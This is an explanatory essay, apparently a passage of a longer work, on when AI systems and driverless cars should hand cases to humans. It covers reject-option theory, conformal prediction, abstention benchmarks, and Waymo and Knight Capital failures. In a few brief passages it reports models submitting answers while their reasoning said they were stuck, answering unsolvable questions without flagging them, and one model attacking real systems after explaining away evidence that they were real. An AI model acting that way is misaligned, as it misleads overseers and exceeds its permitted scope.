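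In terms of costs, the machine should hand a case over if

estimated chance of error > cost of asking ÷ cost of an error

Suppose an error is 100 times as bad as asking a human, so the system should ask when the chance of error is above 1%. If it estimates a 3% chance, acting is on average three times as bad as asking, so it should ask. If it estimates 0.5%, acting is only half as bad, so it should go ahead. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact chance of error, only whether it is above or below the limit.

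Suppose the system estimates a 0.5% risk of error on an unfamiliar case whose true risk is 20%. It acts, with an expected loss of 20, when asking a human would have meant a loss of 1. Even if only one case in 100 is like this, these cases cause two thirds of all errors when the true error rate on the other 99 is 0.1%.

Chow assumed that the machine has the true probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in practice it usually doesn't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate limit for each class of case. This helps if developers know which classes the system misjudges, but not with a class that nobody has thought of.

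### Trading cases for accuracy

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise hands the case to a human. The chest X-ray software that signs off only clearly normal images works this way. Developers can plot the system's errors against the share of cases it handles, then choose a point on the curve.

As an invented example, take 1,000 cases. The system estimates a 40% risk of error for 50 of them, 10% for another 100, 0.5% for another 250 and 0.1% for the remaining 600. With the same costs of 1 and 100, and a person who always answers correctly, the choices are:

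| Cases handed over | Share the system handles | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 32 | 3,185 |
| The 50 riskiest | 95% | 12 | 1,235 |
| The 150 riskiest | 85% | 1.9 | 335 |
| The 400 riskiest | 60% | 0.6 | 460 |

The first 50 handovers prevent 20 errors, or one for every 2.5 handovers. The next 100 prevent one error for every ten handovers, and the last 250 prevent only one for every 200, so preventing an error then costs more than the error would. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns.

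But suppose ten of the 600 apparently safe cases are unfamiliar and have a true risk of 20%. They would add about two errors, doubling the total for a company that hands over the 150 riskiest cases. Handing over the 400 riskiest wouldn't prevent these errors either, because the system ranks the ten cases among its safest.

The curve is therefore only as good as the system's calibration, meaning how well its estimates match how often it is wrong. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested how well language models predict whether they will refuse a request. When Claude models were highly confident, their predictions were almost always right. Llama's confidence was too poorly calibrated to use in deciding which requests to send elsewhere.

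### Learning to defer

The person who receives a case can also be wrong. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the handover rule on records of how both the machine and the person did on similar cases. The machine then hands over a case only if the person's advantage is large enough to justify asking. If people get 5% of such cases wrong, the handover limit in the example rises from 1% to 6%. Considering both records helps because people and machines often fail on different cases, and a person who rarely gets a call may not be paying attention. However, developers have few records of either one handling an unfamiliar kind of case.

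The burden of asking also changes from hour to hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies one person supervising several software agents, and finds that the right choice for each agent depends on how busy the person is and what the other agents need. If a busy hour raises the burden of asking from 1 to 10, the limit rises from 1% to 10%, even with a person who is never wrong. In a blackout, hundreds of cars may ask for help at once, which raises the burden when the cars' own estimates are least reliable.

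A system can ask a stronger model for help instead of a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which a smaller model continually updates its estimate of whether it will succeed, and defers to a larger one when that looks worthwhile. The method worked in simulation, but a mathematical bound shows that its success depends on calibration, and it is not yet known whether current language models are calibrated well enough.

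### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids relying on the system's own estimate of its risk by checking the estimates against a track record. For a robot that chooses between actions, it could work like this:

1. Developers collect 99 past cases with known right answers. For each, they record a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model did badly.
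2. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. In a new case, the robot lists every action whose score is within the limit, which here means every action with a probability of at least 20%.
4. If the list contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a robot planner called KnowNo that lists the options its model rates as likely enough and asks a person when the list has more than one. If somebody says "bring me the cup" and the model gives 55% to the red cup and 40% to the blue one, both are on the list, so the robot asks which one to bring.

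The method guarantees that the list will include the right action in at least 95% of new cases, as long as they come from the same source as the 99 old ones. This is because a new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together, and in 95 of those places it is within the limit.

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but the lists then become long. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports that this makes robots ask too often. To fix this, it has the model first guess what the person might want, then judge each action using those guesses. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead retrains the model to produce shorter lists, which substantially reduces how often it needs help.

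The guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar cases, where a handover matters most. It is an average over all cases, so if 1% of them are unfamiliar, the robot could act wrongly in all of those and still meet the 95% target. It also requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If all 99 old cases come from dry days, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover snow.

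Acting in sequence causes a similar problem, because a robot's earlier moves affect what it meets next. When Yu and colleagues, who built the ARMADA robot system, tried a failure detector based on conformal prediction, it raised false alarms in a large share of successful attempts. They suspect the attempts varied too much for the method because the robots started from random positions in a large workspace. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) handles sequences by setting the limit according to whether whole tasks succeed, instead of judging each action separately. But developers would still have to choose calibration tasks that resemble the later ones.

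ARMADA's detector compares a robot's whole attempt so far with successful human demonstrations, and calls a person if the attempt differs too much from all of them. Its accuracy averaged nearly 95% across four tasks. In a further comparison, it caught 98% of failures at pouring marbles but only 78% at hanging a mug. It can be slow to detect early failures, and it can't be used for tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

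### Why no detector works everywhere

Another approach is to train a detector to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They considered a program that trains only on familiar kinds of input, then must classify new inputs of those kinds and flag any others, whatever they turn out to be. Detection counts as learnable if, as the training data grow, the program's error approaches the lowest error that any rule of its type could achieve.

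Researchers have proved that no program can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones for every possible mix of the two. One reason is that a familiar input and an unfamiliar one can look the same. For example, a traffic signal that has lost power may look identical on camera to a working signal with its lamps hidden by glare. The best response to such an image depends on how common each case is. A program trained only on working signals has no data on that, so it has to use one rule for every possible mix.

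Detection can be impossible even without any overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of neural network, detection is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but there are so many that this doesn't help in practice.

Other results are more encouraging. A suitable program can learn to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if there is a minimum distance between them. A horse on a motorway may differ enough from ordinary traffic, but Koopman's road worker holding a stop sign looks very similar to a pedestrian leaning on one. The theory also suggests that larger networks are more likely to succeed, which gives some support to the hope that scale will help.

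*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extended the impossibility results to the measures commonly used to score detectors. But *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard of learning, non-uniform learnability, which does not require one amount of data to be enough in every case. A developer might then eventually succeed without knowing in advance how much data it will take.

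These theorems rule out a universal detector that learns from familiar data alone, but a detector could still work well for a particular job or by using other information, such as a second sensor.

### Language models that answer anyway

A simpler version of the problem arises when a language model is asked a question that has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight or point out that it is missing.

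Increasing the size of the Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference, on average, to how well they abstained from answering when they should. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing facts. Letting them reason for longer improved their answers to ordinary questions but generally made them abstain less.

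*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but sometimes answer the unsolvable ones anyway, without flagging them. If so, the information needed to flag these problems is already in the model, and further training may get the model to use it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one such training method. Kalai and colleagues also blame tests that reward only accuracy, since a guess then never scores worse than "I don't know".

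### Robots that guess which block you meant

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of models that plan a robot's actions. The test paired 1,250 photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as "Give me the rubber duck" when there is no duck. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, held back on 16.5%.

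Across six models, the rate of stopping was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects matched the description. Within the GPT 5.4 family, model size made little difference, but more reasoning lowered the rate. Yeke and colleagues suspect that reasoning helps a model build a plausible plan when it should stop.

Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. If a person asks for "the wooden block" and there are several, picking the wrong one does little harm, so a robot may be right to guess under Chow's rule. Confidently handing somebody the wrong medicine would be more serious, but the test counts both kinds of guess equally.

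When the researchers told the models that they could decline and gave them examples, the refusal rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT 5.4 Mini. However, the test contains no instructions that a robot should carry out, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The figures therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better judgement rather than general reluctance.

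### Software agents that learned to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both kinds of mistake. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, the agent might have to count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. It could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing facts. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work.

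The researchers scored each agent on the share of gaps it asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that asks fifty questions to find four gaps scores poorly on the second measure.

In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the facts, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.4 did worse, mostly because it rarely asked questions. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

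Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant one, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a one in four chance of being relevant. It also earned a bonus for finding more of the gaps. Scale AI, the company behind the test, reports that a combined score for the two measures rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. A model trained on only one kind of task also improved on the other, which suggests it had learned something general about when to ask.

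Since then, commercial models have improved enormously. In early December 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* included these results:

| Model | Tasks solved when the agent must decide what to ask |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |

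The best agents now do about as well as April's models did when given all the facts. This supersedes the earlier finding that models are bad at knowing when to ask, at least for this kind of gap. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only 24% in the original paper, however, so the set-up has probably changed, and the leaderboard's figures are best compared with one another.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The new models differ in size, reasoning and training all at once, and two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained for this test. Progress was also uneven, as GPT 5.6 Sol solved 32% and the earlier GPT 5.5 solved 40%, although the margins of error overlap. Together with the training experiment, this suggests models learn to ask mainly when developers reward asking.

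Each agent also had three attempts at each task, so an agent that scores 80% may give a user a correct result less often than that. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, a 42% chance of success per attempt would be enough to solve 80% of the tasks. The score also doesn't drop when an agent asks unnecessary questions, and the agents had instructions to ask whenever they couldn't find something out.

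### What this means for the five views

A careful reader can notice that "quick" hasn't been defined, but it is harder to notice that you have misread a situation. Claude Mythos 5 had evidence that the systems it attacked were real, but it explained the evidence away and so had no reason to ask anyone. Cars have driven into construction zones that they failed to recognise. The improvement on HiL-Bench is good evidence that systems are getting better at noticing incomplete instructions, but much weaker evidence that they are getting better at noticing mistakes like these.

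The blind spots that most need new data are the least likely to produce it, which weakens the hope that data will eventually cover nearly everything. When a system wrongly treats a case as familiar, it doesn't call for help, so developers have no call to learn from and may hear of the case only after hard braking or a crash.

If rare situations never run out, as some think, how much the remaining ones matter depends on how reliably a system detects them. The larger fleet in the earlier example met about 70 new kinds of situation a day. If its cars recognised 90% of them as unfamiliar, they would still fail to call a human for seven a day. At 99%, they would miss fewer than one a day.

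Reasoning models have benefited most from the latest results, because an agent that can ask for help no longer has to choose between guessing and giving up. A system's ability to tell when it needs a human also determines whether companies can safely relieve bored supervisors by having them only answer questions.

Narrowing the task fits the theory best. If a designer limits a car to mapped streets, the system can check the car's position against the map without relying on the driving model's confidence. A narrower task can also make most cases outside it differ more from those inside, which makes them easier to detect. But difficult cases remain near the boundary, such as the smoker whose X-ray looks normal.

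### A test that would settle more of it

Developers could test detection directly by removing every recording of roadworks from the training data, training the car, and then counting how often it signals for help at roadworks and on ordinary streets. Huang and colleagues came close when they cut roadworks to a fifth of their training clips, but they measured driving quality, not whether the model could detect that it needed help. Repeating the test with several kinds of situation, and with larger models and more data, would show whether detection improves with scale.

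This would cover only situations that somebody thought to leave out. To find the others, a company could have people check a random sample of the cases its system handled alone, without telling them how confident the system was. If they checked 30,000 cases and found none that should have been handed to a human, the company could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of missed handovers was below one in 10,000. The sample would have to be random, because a sample of low-confidence cases would leave out those in which the system had high confidence but needed a human.

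If larger models flagged nearly all of the left-out situations without calling for help much more often on ordinary streets, companies would have good reason to rely on a system to detect when it needs a person. If detection stopped improving well short of that, they would need maps, extra sensors and random checks to catch what the system misses, even if it rarely called for help.

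## Why foreseen situations still go wrong

A system can recognise a situation, have a response ready for it and still fail. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during a blackout, recalled its cars' software five times and lost its permission to drive on California's freeways. Its engineers had prepared the cars for dead traffic signals, stopped school buses, flooded roads, roadworks and police officers directing traffic, but the cars had trouble with all of them. Waymo's cars still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But most plans for removing the human assume that a system can handle the situations its designers foresaw, and these failures test that assumption well.

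Much of the evidence comes from the recall filings that Waymo sends to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means that it updates their software or limits where they drive.

### Eight hundred cars at dead signals

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated dead signals as four-way stops, as designed, and Waymo reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, that signals began to fail around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

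Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about one long stop for every four dead signals crossed, though Waymo points out that congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops. More than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, somebody had to move a car by hand at least 63 times.

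The cars coped with dead signals at noon and got stuck at them at 5 pm, and the main difference was how many asked for help at once. An example with invented rates shows how this can happen. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 70 × 120 = 8,400 an hour. Suppose that a car normally asks once every two hours, but 15 times an hour in a blackout:

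| Requests per hour | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| From cars outside the blackout | 3,000 × 0.5 = 1,500 | 2,200 × 0.5 = 1,100 |
| From cars inside it | – | 800 × 15 = 12,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 13,100 |
| Share of the assistants' capacity | 18% | 156% |

On an ordinary evening, the assistants would be idle more than four fifths of the time. In the blackout, the backlog would at first grow by 4,700 requests an hour. Because a waiting car makes no new requests, the backlog would level off within about 15 minutes, with around 310 of the 800 cars standing still at any moment. Each request would then take about two and a half minutes.

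In this example, the assistants keep up as long as each car in the blackout requests help no more than about nine times an hour. Such a sharp limit may be why the first hours went smoothly. Stuck cars also make matters worse for each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures showed some Waymos blocking others, and speculated that a poor system for sorting requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond what a staff shortage alone would produce.

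*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the evening. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because the cars still had to get off the streets.

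Waymo called the blackout "a novel challenge". Smith called the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable", and the city wrote that widespread outages and earthquakes "will happen". Waymo had foreseen a dead signal, but apparently not hundreds of cars meeting dead signals on the same evening. Its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. But problems with the hotline had already appeared in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times during an emergency without getting an effective response.

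More recordings of dark signals would have helped little, because the cars could already cross them. The cars had no information that the whole district had lost power. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars that meet dark signals there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If this cut the requests in the example from 15 an hour to 1.5, the assistants would need only 27% of their capacity.

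Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having problems. A Waymo manager said at the hearing that the company didn't immediately cancel trips because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Suspending earlier would have temporarily narrowed the operating conditions, but somebody watching the whole fleet would have had to order it, and the 70 assistants were handling requests from one car at a time. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals.

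These remedies all need a working connection. Smith points out that if the outage had also taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help. They also could not have received a message that a district had lost power.

### Two sensible rules in conflict

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children, and to stay stopped until it has finished. Waymo's cars did stop, but Waymo had also designed them to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

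In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a conflict between yielding to a school bus and not impeding priority vehicles. While a car was yielding, its software might determine that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The software then "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle", so the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

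The cars already had the features for priority vehicles, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. This change exposed a conflict between two older aims. Conflicts like this are hard to find by testing, because a system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that might clash, and one with 1,000 rules has nearly half a million.

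Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the fault had been there all along, Waymo should have found it before the public did. If it was new, the miles driven safely on earlier software had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing supports the view that the fault was new.

Koopman added that he would expect end-to-end machine learning to struggle with rare situations that have their own driving rules. In an end-to-end system, developers train a single model to go from sensor readings to driving decisions. The filing doesn't establish whether this approach was the cause, since it describes a mistake about priorities, which a programmer can also make.

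The fleet loop worked here, but slowly. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October and began installing a correction on November 5, about six weeks after that first case. In the meantime, Waymo's cars kept passing buses, and the company knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour.

Narrowing the cars' operating domain would have been quicker. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when school buses load and unload. According to Koopman, Waymo refused. Koopman also suggested putting safety drivers in the cars or using the online apps that track school buses to avoid them. Staying off the road at bus times would almost certainly have prevented the violations, though it would have meant losing a few hours of service each school day.

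Freeway roadworks caused a similar conflict in 2026. On April 11 and 19, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in six events. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this behaviour to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", "failing to recognize the construction zone", or both.

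Moving into an empty lane to avoid a hazard is normally good driving, but not if the lane is empty because people are working in it. A human driver usually infers from a row of cones that people are working there, so better reasoning might have helped in the Bay Area. In Phoenix, the road authority had planned the closures, and the cars could have had them on their maps without any reasoning.

### Slowing down for deep water

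On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo says that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water. Another empty Waymo had ended up in high water in the city on April 4, according to Traffic Technology Today.

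In this failure, the software detected the danger but chose a response that didn't fit it. Slowing down is often a good compromise when a driver is unsure, as it was for Koopman with the dog on the leash. It helps less with floodwater, because the depth stays hidden as the car gets closer, and a car can lose control in deep water even if it enters slowly.

Under Chow's rule, if driving into deep water is 500 times as bad as turning round, the car should turn round whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 0.2%. The chance is presumably well above that for any water the software classes as potentially impassable.

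More recordings of floods could have taught the model which roads become impassable, but a fleet encounters few floods, and cameras can't easily measure depth. A remote assistant might not have been able to judge the depth from the same images either, although most people would advise against driving into the water. Waymo instead narrowed the domain on the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely.

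That took hours, compared with about six weeks for the school bus correction, but it made the service less available. Waymo temporarily suspended operations in San Antonio, and its cars resumed driving there before they resumed carrying customers, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. As of its May filing, the company was still developing a permanent remedy.

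### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary and come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator.

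In principle, the system had done what advocates of remote assistance recommend. It stopped, detected that it was uncertain and sent a clear question. If it had not sent the question, or if nobody had answered, it would probably have remained stopped for longer.

The safety board has not yet explained the assistant's answer. Distance is an unlikely cause because the assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo gives an average delay of 150 milliseconds for its American assistants, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant replied, which may have made it look as if traffic was free to go.

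Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject an assistant's suggestion, and his office concluded that this case casts doubt on such assurances. One way to decide when to reject an answer is to combine it with the car's own estimate. Suppose that the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and that assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

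(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

The car should therefore stay put. If its initial estimate had been only 50%, the chance after a "No" would be 2%, which may still be too high when children are crossing.

A wrong "No" may put a child in danger, while a wrong "Yes" only means a short wait. Waymo could therefore require a second assistant to confirm every "No" at a school bus. If the two made mistakes independently, this would cut the rate of wrong answers from 2% to 0.04%, but two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake. More training data could also help the car identify the signals with enough confidence that it doesn't need an assistant.

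### Closed lanes again

Waymo's cars returned to freeways on June 25, 2026, with new software meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight than other hazards, and slow the car down whenever it might be in a construction zone. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9.

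On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A day later, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the events on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, and said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving.

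The ban covered only California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways everywhere. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped its freeway rides in the state.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on November 19. The first is for closed freeway lanes, which Waymo says its cars may enter in "unusual circumstances". The second followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions but apparently stopped following them after something temporarily hid the officer from view.

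When an officer directing traffic tells a human driver to wait, the driver knows the instruction still applies if a bus passes between them. Software can act on the instruction only if it stores it for long enough. The research models in Waymo's scaling study received only five seconds of history, so an officer hidden for six seconds would no longer appear in their input. Waymo's commercial software may keep a longer history. A longer memory might help a model in this situation, but more training examples wouldn't, because the model would still have no record of the officer.

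Since Waymo's cars run much the same software, each of the five recalls covers all or nearly all of the driverless fleet at the time:

| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Staying stopped takes priority over getting out of the way | More violations, and a federal inquiry in November 2026 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; permanent remedy still in development in May | San Antonio service paused |
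| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speeds and better information about planned closures | Eleven more closed-lane incidents by November 9 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | None yet; no freeway driving | – |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, completed on November 6 | Too early to tell |

The school bus remedy is the most doubtful of these. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five incidents in November 2025, after Waymo had issued an earlier update. Some of those cars may not yet have received the later correction, which didn't reach the whole fleet until November 17. That delay can't explain the January case, or the March 25 case in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event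 involving a Waymo vehicle*, in which a Waymo passed a school bus. Federal investigators now want to know whether the remedy failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was installed.

After the June recall, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that these repeated failures cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes. He wondered whether the switch to end-to-end learning had made fixes harder to get right. The question is reasonable because changing a written rule affects the cases it covers, whereas retraining a network can change its behaviour in ways that developers have to discover by testing.

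A fix for a rare failure is also hard to check on the road. Suppose cars wrongly enter one in every 500 closed lanes they meet, and after an update they pass 500 closures without a mistake. Even if the update had changed nothing, there would be a (1 − 1/500)^500, or 37%, chance of seeing no mistakes. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 1,500 closures without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

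Even that assumes independent trials, and cars with the same software don't make independent mistakes. Waymo's filings and the press reports list 24 freeway incidents from April to November 2026, and 18 of them happened on four days. When one car misreads a set of cones, the next is likely to misread them too. This suggests a remedy that doesn't require better driving. As soon as one car enters a closed lane, Waymo could bar all the others from that stretch of road until a person has looked at it.

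Koopman would like federal regulators to set standard tests for high-risk situations such as school buses. A test track can stage a closed lane hundreds of times a week, with varied cones, lighting and traffic, so a company could learn in days what might take months to learn from its fleet. He acknowledges that passing would not prove the cars are safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable ones off the road. He also suggests that states give driverless fleets something like penalty points, so that repeated violations force a company to stop driving in the conditions where they occurred. California's freeway ban works similarly, except that the DMV had to decide for itself how many violations were too many.

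Waymo maintains that its cars outperform comparable human drivers. Koopman estimates that they have been perhaps ten times worse than people at obeying the law around school buses, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Both claims can be true, because the crash rate is an average over all driving, and driving near school buses is a tiny part of that.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

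Stock-trading software can do a lot of damage before anyone understands what is wrong. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

Knight knew that a new trading programme was due to start at the New York Stock Exchange that morning and had prepared for it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused an old setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg back on.

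Power Peg was supposed to send out small orders until it had filled a customer's large one. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares, so the function would no longer stop once the large order was filled. That morning it handled 212 customer orders and produced about four million trades. As with Waymo's school buses, an update had exposed an older fault that had caused no trouble until then.

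People had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but the firm hadn't designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the losses began, engineers guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function then started on those servers as well.

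A second technician checking all eight servers probably would have caught the fault. More market data or a better trading model would not have helped, because the fault had nothing to do with predicting prices. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Unwanted positions grew past $6 billion so quickly that a working limit would have stopped the trading within seconds, even though nobody at Knight had thought about what the eighth server might do.
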